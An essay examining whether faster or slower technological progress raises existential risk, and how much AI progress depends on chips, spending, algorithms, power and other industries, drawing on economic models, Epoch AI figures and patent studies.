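If both kinds of risk exist, an intermediate speed may be safest. Let v be the speed of progress relative to today, and suppose the yearly hazard is a + bv², with a for state risk and b for transition risk. The risk for each year's worth of progress at today's speed is then a/v + bv, which is smallest when v is the square root of a/b. If a is 0.8% and b is 0.2%, the safest speed is twice today's. If the values are swapped, it is half today's. Today's total hazard is 1% a year in both cases, so the total alone doesn't determine whether speeding up or slowing down would be safer.

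The revised version of *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) concludes that the safest growth rate is typically positive and "may easily be high". Below that rate, faster growth makes people both richer and safer. A passage from the revision, quoted in the business newsletter 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), adds that the safest rate can be finite when transition risk rises more than proportionally with speed, but stays above zero as long as there is any state risk. The newsletter argues that this dismantles the case for a technological pause and advises executives that risk "is outrun". But the safest rate may be above zero and still well below the present one, as the example with a and b exchanged shows.

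### What a sensible government would do

So far we have assumed rather than explained that the hazard eventually falls, although technology seems mostly to have raised it until now. Trammell and Aschenbrenner offer a reason to expect it to fall: people will pay more for safety as they get richer.

In this version, A is the most that people could consume. A planner lets them consume a fraction x of it and gives up the rest to reduce the hazard, either by banning risky methods of production or by paying for things like pandemic detection. The hazard is

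h = c × A^α × x^β

where c, α and β are positive constants. With x fixed, better technology always makes the world more dangerous. But β is larger than α, so a society that keeps its consumption where it was and puts all its new wealth into safety becomes safer.

How much safety the planner buys depends on γ, a measure of how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing when γ is 1, but less than the previous doubling when γ is above 1, so wealthy people have much to lose from a catastrophe and little to gain from consuming more. The planner at first accepts new dangers for the sake of higher living standards, then later spends heavily on safety, and the hazard falls. Economists call this pattern a Kuznets curve, and some have described pollution the same way. If γ is above 1, the hazard falls quickly enough for people to have a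 chance of surviving indefinitely, but if it is 1 or below, even the planner's best policy only postpones the catastrophe.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate this with a simulation that begins in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. They set γ at 1.5, growth at 2% a year and today's hazard at 0.1% a year. The hazard peaks in about 2050 and in the long run falls by 0.4% a year, so it takes more than 170 years to halve. The chance of surviving from now on is about 65%.

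Even in a model that favours speed, jumping ten years ahead in all technology would raise the chance of survival by only about 0.7 percentage points. A fairly modest safety measure, cutting the hazard by a tenth for some eighty years, would do roughly as much. Faster progress is therefore a rather weak way to make the world safer, even in this model.

Policy also makes faster progress look better when the risk comes from invention itself. Once the planner has started to spend on safety, a brief acceleration lowers the total risk if z is below 1 + β/(γ − 1). With the simulation's values of 2 for β and 1.5 for γ, the cut-off is 5 instead of 1. However, this assumes that one safety measure can protect against any number of experiments at once. Testing wastewater for new viruses fits that assumption, but protective equipment doesn't, because every laboratory needs its own. Trammell and Aschenbrenner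 acknowledge that their formula overstates the benefit of sharing safety measures across experiments, and that in other plausible models policy would probably not make faster progress safer.

The planner is the weakest part of the argument, because real governments may not behave like the planner. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite work by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who argue that governments spend far too little on preventing catastrophes, even if they care mainly about people alive today. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that compete to build human-level AI and divide their resources between speed and safety. In the model, giving every firm more resources always brings the AI closer, but it can make disaster more or less likely, depending on which side of a cut-off the firms are on. Greater wealth might therefore make AI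 companies safer or more reckless.

In the model, growth makes the world safer largely because it leads the planner to impose severe regulation sooner. The model therefore does not support calls for both faster technology and less regulation.

### Science and engineered pandemics

In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (2023), Matt Clancy, a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, quantifies a similar trade-off. He asks whether a philanthropist should pay to make scientific institutions work better. Faster science makes people healthier and richer, but it may also help terrorists design viruses far deadlier than natural ones. Clancy assumes that at some point biology will advance far enough to cause a sudden jump in this risk, beginning a "time of perils".

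The model compares an extra year of science with an extra year's delay before the perils begin. Delay has value because it gives people a chance to avoid the perils altogether. For example, AI developed outside universities might provide a defence against engineered viruses before biologists work out how to make the viruses. Clancy estimates the benefits of science from its past effects on income and health. In his preferred version, the average dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as giving a dollar to someone earning $50,000 a year.

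If there is no chance that civilisation ends, science remains worthwhile as long as the new dangers kill less than about 0.15% of people each year. With a world population of eight billion, that is 12 million deaths every year. To see whether the risk is anywhere near this, Clancy uses a forecasting tournament in which 170 people spent dozens of hours discussing threats to humanity. About half were superforecasters, who have good records in predicting shorter-term events, and the rest were experts in the subjects concerned. Their median forecasts for an engineered pathogen that kills more than 1% of humanity within five years were:

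| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.25% | 1.5% | 4% |
| Experts | 1.22% | 8% | 10.25% |

These numbers are alarming, but they imply far fewer deaths than the break-even level. For example, a 10% chance of losing 5% of humanity over the next 75 years amounts to an expected loss of less than 0.01% a year. Clancy finds that the benefits of science outweigh the harm from pandemics of this kind under a range of assumptions about population, health and when the perils begin.

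Including the risk of extinction changes the model's answer on whether to speed up science. The experts' estimate of the yearly risk of extinction is about 140 times the superforecasters', even though the two groups had debated each other at length. If the experts are right, one version of the model implies that we shouldn't speed science up if the future is worth more than 100 years of present welfare. If the superforecasters are right, the future would have to be worth vastly more than that for the same conclusion to hold. Because the two estimates are so far apart, we can't draw a firm conclusion from the model.

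In the forum post *Report on the Desirability of Science Given New Biotech Risks*, Clancy himself considers better science very unlikely to be bad overall. He trusts the lower forecasts more, thinks dangerous biology may arrive whatever happens to scientific institutions, and expects science to find countermeasures. Critics replying to the post objected that his model discounts the future by a fixed percentage every year. At 1% a year, a flourishing civilisation 10,000 years from now counts for practically nothing, so by this reasoning our distant ancestors should have given up our entire existence for a slight improvement in their own lives. Others defended discounting as a rough allowance for how little anyone can foresee. That makes sense for most policies, but less for extinction, because its effects 10,000 years later are unusually easy to predict.

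The forecasts concern pathogens, so none of these figures measures the danger from AI. The forecasts come from a tournament that ended before Clancy first published the report in 2023. He left AI out partly because large companies drive its progress, while universities still make most of the basic discoveries in biology. Better academic institutions would therefore speed up dangerous biology more directly than they would speed up AI. Comparing his break-even figure of 0.15% with a forecast of deaths caused by AI would therefore be a mistake.

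### One index or two

The arguments for and against speeding up "everything" all assume that every technology advances together. Ord imagines all of civilisation's development happening sooner. In Clancy's main comparison, a year of science brings the time of perils a year closer. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simplest model, a single variable, A, represents weapons, vaccines, computers and AI, so advancing vaccines by a year also advances AI by a year, a pass-through of one. Because the model assumes that AI and other technology are tightly linked, it can't be used to test whether they are.

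The mathematician John von Neumann thought the assumption was close to the truth. In a 1955 essay quoted by Clancy, he argued that the useful and harmful parts of technology are too intertwined to separate "the lions from the lambs". Attempts to keep military science apart from the rest, he wrote, had worked for perhaps five years at a time. Clancy replies that five years could be very valuable if AI is about to transform the world.

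Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that their basic result applies only when every influence on the hazard speeds up equally. In their counterexample, the hazard is the level of technology, A, multiplied by x = (1 + t)^−2, which represents safety policies that improve on their own schedule. If technology grows as (1 + t)^0.5, the hazard falls quickly enough for X, the total hazard over time, to be finite. If technology grows as (1 + t)^1.5, the hazard falls too slowly, X is infinite and catastrophe is certain. With a starting hazard of 10% per period, the faster growth cuts the chance of survival from 82% to zero.

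A model with separate indices for AI and for preparation shows what this could mean for a general slowdown. The numbers here are invented. Suppose AI has to go through twenty years' worth of dangerous progress, measured at today's speed. Each year's worth carries a hazard of 5% at today's level of preparation, and every ten years' worth of preparation halves that hazard. If AI moves at a times its present speed and preparation at p times, then

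X = ∫ 0.05 × a × 2^(−pt/10) dt, from t = 0 to t = 20/a

and only the ratio of p to a affects the result.

| Change | Speed of AI (a) | Speed of preparation (p) | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 58% |
| Everything twice as fast | 2 | 2 | 58% |
| AI alone at half speed | 0.5 | 1 | 71% |
| General slowdown that mostly spares AI | 0.9 | 0.5 | 50% |
| General slowdown that mostly affects AI | 0.5 | 0.9 | 69% |

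Changing the speed of everything equally has no effect on the risk of catastrophe, as Christiano said in 2013. Slowing AI alone helps considerably. A general slowdown can be nearly as good or harmful, depending on whether it delays AI more than the people preparing for it. We couldn't tell these two slowdowns apart with a single index of progress.

Slowing AI can still do harm by prolonging exposure to other dangers. If AI moves at half speed, the dangerous period lasts forty years instead of twenty. Suppose there is also a 1% chance each year of a nuclear war or pandemic that ends civilisation, and that advanced AI would eliminate this risk. The extra twenty years then add 0.2 to X, which cancels the whole benefit of slowing AI. If the yearly chance is 0.1%, they add only 0.02. So someone who thinks the world is already very dangerous and expects AI to make it safe has a good reason to oppose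 even a slowdown confined to AI.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* develops a more detailed version for AI itself, with one index for what AI can do and another for what researchers know about making it safe. Some of the risk accumulates each month a powerful model is in use, and some comes with each step to a stronger model. Slowing down adds months of use without making any step less dangerous, so delay alone increases the total risk. The model's numbers are based on the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not on measurement. In the model, the chance of permanently losing control of AI is 75% at full speed.

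The chance falls to 8% if a company first puts all its computing into safety research and then follows its original development plan several months late, even when safety research is only just productive enough for the plan to work. The company can do this because the supply of computing keeps growing while AI development is on hold. In the model, the supply quadruples in a year, so a company that starts a year late needs only an eighth of its computing, instead of half, to follow the original plan, and can use much of the rest for safety. A general slowdown that also held back the supply of chips would remove much of this advantage.

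## How much of AI's progress comes from other technology

The computing power available for AI grows partly because chips improve and partly because companies buy more of them. A general slowdown in technology might slow the improvement in chips without much affecting how many companies buy. To estimate how much of AI's progress comes from other technology, we therefore have to separate these two sources of growth from each other and from the improvements AI researchers make to their own methods.

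### Spending, chips and algorithms

Researchers usually combine all three in one quantity called effective compute. This is training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If a new method gets the same result with half the calculations, effective compute doubles with the same chips.

According to Epoch AI's figures for November 2026, the compute used to train the leading language models has grown by a factor of 5 each year since 2020, while the cost of training them has grown by a factor of 3.5 each year. The amount of computing that a dollar buys has therefore grown by a factor of 1.43 each year, close to the 1.49 that Epoch AI estimates separately from chip sales.

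For algorithms, a common figure is 3, meaning that researchers need a third as much computing each year to reach the same performance. Multiplying everything together, effective compute grows by a factor of 3.5 × 1.43 × 3 = 15 a year. Because the factors multiply, we need logarithms to turn them into shares:

spending: log 3.5 / log 15 = 46%

chips: log 1.43 / log 15 = 13%

algorithms: log 3 / log 15 = 41%

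Using 1.49 for chips instead raises their share to 14.5%.

These shares are rough. The training figures begin in 2020, the chip sales cover 2023 to 2025, and much of the evidence on algorithms is older. Epoch AI finds that chip performance per dollar rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The 49% average (range 36% to 66%) relies on the peak speeds that manufacturers advertise.

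Counting calculations may also understate what new hardware contributes, because chips often have to wait for data from memory or from other chips. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

The cost figure covers only the final training run, which is a small part of what companies spend on research computing. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put final runs at about 10% of that spending at OpenAI, 12% at the Chinese company Z.ai and 23% at its rival MiniMax. The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data and models that the companies never released.

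Algorithms are the largest source of uncertainty. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), the researcher Anson Ho collects estimates of how fast they improve. Two studies give a central figure of 3 times a year, one gives 6 and another 16, and the error bars run from almost no progress to several hundredfold. Ho's own best guess is 10, with an 80% chance that the truth lies between 2 and 50. The shares change accordingly:

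| Yearly gain from algorithms | Spending | Chips | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 54% | 15% | 30% |
| 3 times | 46% | 13% | 41% |
| 10 times | 32% | 9% | 59% |
| 50 times | 23% | 6% | 71% |

Better chips have the smallest share in every row. This share doesn't measure how much AI progress would change if chip progress sped up or slowed down, so its small size doesn't show that AI hardly depends on progress in other technology.

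### Why the shares mislead

If every improvement in chips arrived a year late and nothing else changed, effective compute would be lower by a factor of 1.43. Since effective compute grows 15-fold a year, AI companies would make up the loss in 0.13 years, or about seven weeks. The pass-through from chips to AI would then equal the accounting share.

But slower chip progress would probably change spending too. Companies multiply their spending by 3.5 each year partly because better chips make larger models worth training. If chips improved more slowly, companies might raise spending more slowly, or they might spend even more to make up for it. We can't tell which from the accounting, because it only records what happened.

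The shares also describe only recent growth and leave out the earlier technological progress that AI built on. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's GB300 chip delivers about 37 times as much performance per dollar as the company's P100 did in 2016. A company limited to the P100 would need about 37 times the budget for the same training run, which would have been impossible at any budget with 1980s chips.

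Spending on AI also depends on other technology. Much of the money comes from companies that grew rich on search, online shopping and business software. If those industries had developed more slowly, there would have been less to spend on AI.

### Whether algorithms need more chips

The accounting assumes that algorithmic progress would have happened with any amount of computing. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption. An earlier study had estimated that training language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, and the paper tried to identify which inventions were responsible.

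They started with a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. They replaced its modern components with older ones, one at a time, and measured how much more computing the model needed to predict text equally well. Most of the improvements reduced the computing needed by less than a factor of two. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate results suggested that a modern transformer would be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, the type of network that transformers replaced, but the measured figure was 7.9.

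The researchers then trained both types at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The transformer's advantage therefore grew with scale, whereas the other improvements they tested gave about the same benefit at every size.

Extended to the computing budgets of 2023, these curves imply a 352-fold gain from switching to transformers. A better rule for dividing computing between the size of a model and the amount of text it learns from (Chinchilla scaling) contributed a further factor of 3.7, which also depends on scale. All other changes contributed a factor of 2.6. Multiplied together, the gains come to about 3,360-fold, and the two that depend on scale make up 88% of the total in logarithms.

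That percentage is a share of the gain the researchers could reconstruct, which is 6.5 times smaller than the earlier estimate. The same two changes would account for about 72% of the full 22,000.

Even the lower figure would mean that much of what looks like a steady flow of new ideas came from applying a couple of old ones with more and more chips. Gundlach and colleagues think algorithms may have improved only about 20-fold in a decade at the scale of the small experiments. Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, which is a 32-fold increase over a decade. The researchers conclude that a shortage of energy or chips, or a legal limit on computing, could slow algorithmic progress substantially.

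The gain needed both the transformer and more computing, so there is no correct way to divide the credit between them. At the computing budgets of 2017, when the transformer appeared, the fitted curves already give it an advantage of about 77 times, which chips alone would not have provided. If computing had stayed at the level of the experiments, that advantage would have been perhaps a tenth as large.

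The study's main weakness is that its models were far smaller than any that companies sell, so, as Ho objects, the researchers had to extrapolate across about five orders of magnitude. When they assumed that the difference between the two curves was 25% larger or smaller, the two changes still accounted for most of the reconstructed gain. Ho's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that models improved a good deal in the year before he wrote although training compute grew little, so something other than scale must have contributed.

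He suspects better training data. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) reports an experiment that supports him. The experimenters trained small models on combinations of published model-building recipes and public text collections, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. Switching from the oldest text to the newest was equivalent to a 12-fold increase in computing, while switching from the oldest recipe to the newest was equivalent to a 3.7-fold increase.

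Filtering web pages more carefully doesn't obviously require better chips, so this part of AI progress might continue even if chips stopped improving. But the experimenters warn that data quality may matter less for large models, which can absorb a lot of poor text without harm. Most of the collections were also selected from the same web archive, and filtering a fixed archive can only help so much. The recipes may have been most valuable for keeping large training runs from breaking down, which small experiments wouldn't show. This would be another way in which algorithms and chips depend on each other.

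Finding better algorithms takes computing too. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a University of Chicago team reports that the largest past advances it reviewed needed a great deal of computing to develop and confirm. Researchers without enough chips can't tell which innovations will work at large scale. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale" (quoted by Ho).

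### What this does to the pass-through

We can get a sense of how much this matters by letting part of the algorithmic gain depend on training compute. Suppose that 88% of the threefold yearly gain comes from growth in training compute, and the rest arrives on its own schedule. Effective compute then grows in proportion to training compute raised to the power 1 + k, where

k = 0.88 × log 3 / log 5 = 0.6

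Each doubling of training compute would roughly triple effective compute. The table shows how many years each of two one-year delays would set AI back, with and without this effect.

| What arrives a year late | Algorithms independent of scale | 88% of algorithmic gains depend on scale |
|---|---|---|
| Improvements in chip price-performance | 0.13 | 0.21 |
| All growth in training compute | 0.59 | 0.95 |

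The right-hand column is best read as an upper limit, because some of the 88% came from inventing the transformer rather than making it bigger. The table also assumes that companies don't change their plans, and it measures AI progress only by effective compute.

Even so, the rows differ greatly. If chips stopped improving, companies could still buy more of the existing ones, and AI would lose seven to eleven weeks for each year of delay. If companies could not get more chips, or the electricity to run them, AI would lose most of a year. The effect of a general slowdown on AI would therefore depend more on whether factories and power companies could keep expanding than on whether engineers kept designing better chips.

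### Cheaper models and Moore's law

The falling price of using AI offers another way to compare chips with algorithms. Some of the same researchers studied why the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. Gundlach and colleagues first removed the effect of competition by looking only at open-weight models. Anyone can download and run these models, so sellers can't charge much more than their costs. They then removed the effect of cheaper hardware, which Tadepalli puts at about 1.3 times a year in their data. This left a factor of about 3 a year for algorithms.

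On a logarithmic scale, chips account for 11% to 16% of the fall in price, similar to their share in training. But "algorithms" here means everything except hardware and competition. It includes distillation, in which a small model learns from the answers of a large one that took many chips to train. Tadepalli cites an estimate that developers can make a model about ten times cheaper to run by using ten to a hundred times as much computing to train it. Some of the saving that the study attributes to algorithms therefore comes from heavier spending on training.

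Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion, that Moore's law has been the main driver of AI. They model AI research with a standard economic formula:

Y = A × K^0.2 × L^0.8

Y is the output of AI research, K is the stock of computing power, L is the number of computer scientists, and A covers everything else. The exponents come from the accounts of American research firms, where about 80% of the value produced goes to employees, and were not adjusted to fit the history of AI.

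In this formula, doubling the number of researchers raises output by 74%, while doubling computing raises it by 15%. Computing is the main driver only because it has grown so much faster. If it doubles every two years, its exponent of 0.2 makes output double every ten years, which is about how fast AI papers and patents have multiplied. The number of researchers would have to grow by nearly 9% a year for decades to contribute as much.

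The disagreement with the 13% share comes mostly from the different periods studied. Douglas and Verstyuk cover five decades in which spending on computers grew modestly and prices collapsed. Computing that doubles every two years grows about 34-million-fold in fifty years, which no industry could have achieved by spending more. Epoch AI's figures cover a few unusual years in which companies multiplied their budgets.

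Their measure of computing also covers every computer in the American economy, which assumes that AI uses a constant fraction of that computing. They doubt this assumption. Nvidia's revenue rose from the equivalent of 3% of American investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18% in 2022, so AI's fraction was probably growing. The number of papers is also a poor measure of what AI can do. An index they built from benchmarks doubled about every three years or slightly faster, which fits the formula better if computing for AI grew faster than computing in general.

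Budgets can't keep multiplying by 3.5 each year, because companies would run out of money. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. If training budgets eventually grew by 3% a year, about as fast as a healthy economy, better chips would provide over 90% of further growth in training compute. AI would again depend on chip progress roughly as it did for most of its history, and a general technological slowdown that began then would delay AI more than one that began today.

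### From graphics chips to AI chips

For a long time AI researchers used whatever chips other industries had paid to develop. The most important were graphics chips, which do many simple calculations at once to draw the pictures in video games. Neural networks need the same kind of arithmetic. AlexNet, the image-recognition program that set off the present AI boom in 2012, was trained on two graphics cards made for gamers. Its inventors contributed almost nothing to developing those cards, and would have had to wait for them if demand for video games had been weaker.

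High-bandwidth memory has a similar history. It consists of stacks of memory chips placed next to the processor so that data can reach the processor faster. SemiAnalysis' *AI Capacity Constraints* traces it to the chipmaker AMD, which predicted in 2008 that memory for gaming chips would soon use too much power. AMD pioneered the technology, but Nvidia and Google became the largest buyers.

Companies now design the leading AI chips specifically for AI. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) describes Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell lines, which descend from graphics chips, alongside Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium. One company in Taiwan makes nearly all of them.

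Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used more than 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip supply chain constraints*. They used a similar share of the most advanced packaging, the process that joins memory and processors into one unit. These two industries now exist almost entirely for AI, so it makes little sense to count their progress as general technological progress that happens to help AI.

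In 2024 and 2025, however, the same four companies used only about 11% of the world's most advanced logic wafers, the discs from which manufacturers cut processors. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* lists phones, personal computers and networking equipment among the wafers' other uses. Phone buyers therefore still help pay for the factories that make AI chips, much as gamers once paid for the chips' designs.

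How much AI's progress depends on any particular industry can change a great deal over time. A year's delay in video games would probably have held AI back in 2010, but would hardly matter now. Advanced packaging was unimportant to AI in 2010, but a year's delay in it today would slow AI considerably.

### Memory, packaging and power

AI also depends on equipment that is much more ordinary. *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026), a presentation by the International Energy Agency, reports that new data centres are being delayed by shortages of gas turbines, transformers, grid connections, transmission lines, memory and advanced packaging. The delays can last for years. Because these shortages limit how fast companies can build, the agency has kept its forecast of data centres' electricity use in 2030 close to the one it made in 2025, despite the surge in investment.

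Some of the shortages are getting worse. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the IEA expects the shortage of high-bandwidth memory to last until at least the end of 2027 and reports growing local opposition to data centres.

Bottlenecks like these are the clearest reason to distrust accounting shares. An electrical transformer is a small part of the cost of a data centre, but the chips are useless until it arrives. If the transformer is what's holding up the project, a year's delay in making it could delay the whole project by a year, while the same delay might not matter if transformers were plentiful.

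Companies can sometimes work around a shortage. Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* reports that some American developers have stopped waiting for grid power and are burning gas on site. This eases the shortage of grid power but adds to the shortage of gas turbines, since data centres' orders for them rose by 70% in 2025.

Developers have also increased training compute by running training for longer. Epoch AI's *Longest training run* attributes about a third of the growth since 2018 to this. Runs of more than about nine months don't make economic sense, and the leading companies should reach that limit around 2027. After that, they would need even more chips to keep training compute growing at the same pace.

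The supply of chips is growing more slowly than the largest training runs. Epoch AI estimates that the total power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows by a factor of 2.5 a year, half the growth rate of training compute. The largest runs can outgrow the supply for a while by taking a bigger share of it, but not indefinitely. Once they can no longer do so, AI companies will depend more heavily on how quickly the makers of memory, turbines and electrical transformers can expand.

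### Competition for the same resources

AI also competes with other technologies for money, equipment and people. Capital spending by five big technology companies passed $400 billion in 2025 and was due to rise by another 75% in 2026, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. This is more than the world invests in producing oil and gas, according to the agency's presentation.

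That comparison shows how big the boom is, but not that it has taken money from anyone. If the five companies had not built data centres, they might have returned the cash to shareholders, who might have spent it on holidays or invested it in drug companies. To show that AI has diverted money, we would need evidence that it has reduced investment elsewhere or made borrowing more expensive.

The case is stronger for physical equipment whose production takes years to expand, such as gas turbines. Data centres also wait for grid connections alongside wind farms, solar farms and batteries. The IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* counts more than 2,500 gigawatts of such projects in queues around the world. But the agency thinks countries could connect up to 1,600 gigawatts of them fairly soon by using existing grids better and making rules more flexible, so much of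 the queue results from how countries run their grids rather than from AI's demand. Manufacturers may also respond to the AI boom by building factories that later supply everyone else.

How closely AI's chip supply is tied to other industries depends on the component. Epoch AI thinks that AI companies could fairly easily outbid other buyers for additional advanced wafers. Phone and computer makers would then have to pay more or wait. A slump in the phone industry could also leave more wafers for AI, at least until the chipmaker cut back its investment. But a slump elsewhere would free very little packaging capacity, because AI companies already use nearly all of it.

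There is less evidence on where AI staff come from. Tadepalli cites estimates that the number of staff at AI laboratories has grown by about 140% a year since the release of ChatGPT, while research and engineering staff across the whole sector have grown by about 23% a year. The figures don't show whether the new staff left other fields, moved between AI companies or came straight from university.

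If AI were making computer scientists scarce, their pay should have risen faster than everyone else's. Douglas and Verstyuk find that their premium over average wages has stayed constant since 1970. However, the figures cover a broad group of computing jobs, and most of the period came before the AI boom. Losing a few thousand highly paid researchers to AI could seriously harm fields such as chip design or computational biology without visibly changing average pay across that group.

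## Whether technologies have advanced together in the past

If AI depends heavily on other technology, the two should have tended to speed up and slow down together, perhaps with a delay. Two rising indices can correlate almost perfectly without doing so. Suppose that lasers and medical scanners both start at 100 on some index of quality and roughly double in four years (the numbers are invented):

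| Year | Lasers | Growth | Scanners | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | | 100 | |
| 1 | 110 | 10% | 130 | 30% |
| 2 | 143 | 30% | 143 | 10% |
| 3 | 157 | 10% | 186 | 30% |
| 4 | 204 | 30% | 204 | 10% |

The two indices have a correlation of 0.95, where 1 would be a perfect match, but their growth rates have a correlation of −1, because each technology speeds up exactly when the other slows down.

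Growth rates can mislead as well. Fast years for lasers and scanners alternate, which could mean that scanner makers take a year to adopt better lasers, or that scanners influence lasers instead. It could also mean that neither influences the other, since a government that gave its research grants to laser physicists one year and scanner makers the next would produce the same table. A useful test therefore has to compare growth rates, try different lags, look for causes that the technologies share, and cover far more than two technologies.

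### What patents show

*Technological interdependencies predict innovation dynamics* (Pichler, Lafond and Farmer, 2020) examines whether patenting grows faster in fields that draw on fast-growing fields. It covers 9.83 million US patents granted between 1836 and 2017, sorted into about 650 fields. The patents' citations to earlier patents show which fields each field draws on.

Patenting in a field tends to grow faster when patenting grows faster in the fields it cites. This holds whether growth is measured over one year, five years or ten, and the relationship is stronger over longer periods. When researchers shuffled the citations 1,000 times so that each field appeared to cite random others, the correlation vanished. A boom in patenting across all fields therefore can't explain the result, because it would have made each field's growth just as similar to that of random fields. A boom in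 a group of related fields still could. For example, strong demand for computers could raise patenting in both chips and software even if the engineers in each learned nothing from the other.

The researchers' model assumes that new knowledge in a field depends on the research effort there and on the existing knowledge in the fields it draws on. In the long run, this gives

g<sub>i</sub> = a<sub>i</sub> + β × Σ<sub>j</sub> W<sub>ij</sub> g<sub>j</sub>

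where g<sub>i</sub> is the growth rate of field i, a<sub>i</sub> is the contribution of its own research effort, and W<sub>ij</sub> is the share of its citations that go to field j (including itself). If β were zero, every field would advance independently. If it were above 1, growth would feed on itself without limit. The estimates run from 0.85 for one-year growth to 0.94 for ten-year growth.

In an example where two fields cite each other as often as themselves and β is 0.5, one field grows by 2.75% a year and the other by 4.25%. If research effort in the slower field starts growing twice as fast, that field's growth rate rises by 1.5 percentage points and the other's by 0.5, a third as much. If β were 0.9, the other field's growth rate would rise by more than four-fifths as much as the slower field's. An estimate near 0.9 therefore seems to imply that technologies are very tightly linked.

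That estimate is probably too high as a measure of influence. The main equation has a constant for each field but none for each year, so when patenting rises nationwide, the model attributes some of the rise to neighbouring fields. Real fields also cite one another much less evenly than the two in the example. In the model, five fields benefit more from other fields' research than from their own. One is multipurpose hand tools, which relies heavily on patents for diagnosis and surgery.

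Pichler and colleagues also gave the model a harder test, forecasting. They fitted it to data up to 2002, predicted patenting from 2003 to 2017, and compared the results with standard forecasts based only on each field's own past. When they gave the model the neighbours' actual growth, which no real forecaster would have, its average error was smaller by an amount equal to 28% of the true number of patents. Without that information, the improvement was 20%. The model was significantly better for 41% of fields and significantly worse for 18%. Knowing a field's neighbours is useful, but some of the improvement may come from the model pulling extreme forecasts towards the average.

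Patent citations are an imperfect measure of how technologies are linked, because applicants sometimes cite strategically and examiners differ in what they require. *A new mapping of technological interdependence* (Fronzetti Colladon, Guardabascio and Venturini, 2023) avoids this problem by comparing the wording of 6.5 million US patent abstracts from 1976 to 2021. A sector becomes more inventive within about five years of a burst of invention in neighbouring sectors, but the effect then fades. Becoming better connected to the rest of technology takes more than five years to benefit a sector, but that benefit lasts longer. A slowdown in other fields might therefore take years to affect AI through the flow of ideas, although a shortage of chips would affect it sooner.

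The paper also cites an earlier study in which invention in the fields that supply knowledge explained 14% of the variation in invention in the fields that use it. This effect is substantial, but most of the variation has other causes.

These links also change in strength over time. Both patent studies find stronger links in recent decades. *Did a feedback mechanism between propositional and prescriptive knowledge create modern growth?* (Koschnick, 2026) examines about 300,000 English book titles and patent descriptions from 1600 to 1800. In the early seventeenth century, technical works that drew on science were no more original than others, and may have been less so. The relationship between science and technology became positive only around 1740. Spillovers from poetry, drama and travel writing showed no such change, so a general shift in how people wrote is unlikely to explain it. Because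 these links change, any pass-through we estimate from the past may be wrong for a period in which AI itself does research.

### What patents miss

Fang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Patents in the United States and China*, trained a language model to identify AI patents. In 2023 these made up 21.2% of all patents granted in the United States and 20.5% of those in China. Patent citations between the two countries have increased despite their political disputes. Chinese AI patents are more likely than other Chinese patents to cite American work, while American AI patents are less likely than other American patents to cite Chinese work. AI in China therefore seems to draw on American knowledge more than other Chinese technology does, so a slowdown in American AI research might also slow China's.

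The study provides less evidence on how AI depends on other fields. The researchers' model found AI patents that the US patent office had missed, and these cite non-AI patents less often than chance would predict. But inventors in most fields mainly cite patents from their own field. Someone who trains a neural network on a graphics card also has no reason to cite the patents behind the card, so citations can show almost none of AI's dependence on chips.

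Patent counts are also a poor measure of AI progress, because companies can keep a method secret or publish it without patenting it, and a trivial patent counts as much as a major one. American patents on language processing reached 7,930 in 2020 and then declined somewhat, just as language models became useful enough for hundreds of millions of people. AI patents of all kinds also fell in the United States after 2020.

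AI patents are hard to identify. Fang and colleagues find that the patent office's own data set misses nearly 63% of real AI patents, and that about 60% of the patents it labels as AI are not. Pichler and colleagues keep the list of fields fixed, which leaves out the emergence of new ones, so their results are better evidence about established technologies than about a field changing as fast as AI.

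### The AI winters

AI research has gone through two "AI winters", periods of lost funding and confidence, from roughly 1974 to 1980 and 1987 to 1993. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reported to British research funders that AI had not achieved what its researchers had promised, and they cut their support. The second winter followed a boom in expert systems, programs that apply rules written by hand. These were expensive to maintain and failed in unfamiliar cases, and the market for the specialised computers that ran many of them collapsed in 1987.

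Chips kept improving during the AI winters, so better computers were clearly not enough to keep AI research going. In *Summary*, a digest of a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad, Harris (2024) reports that the best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, which is a doubling every two years. At that average pace, the number of transistors would have grown about eightfold during each winter.

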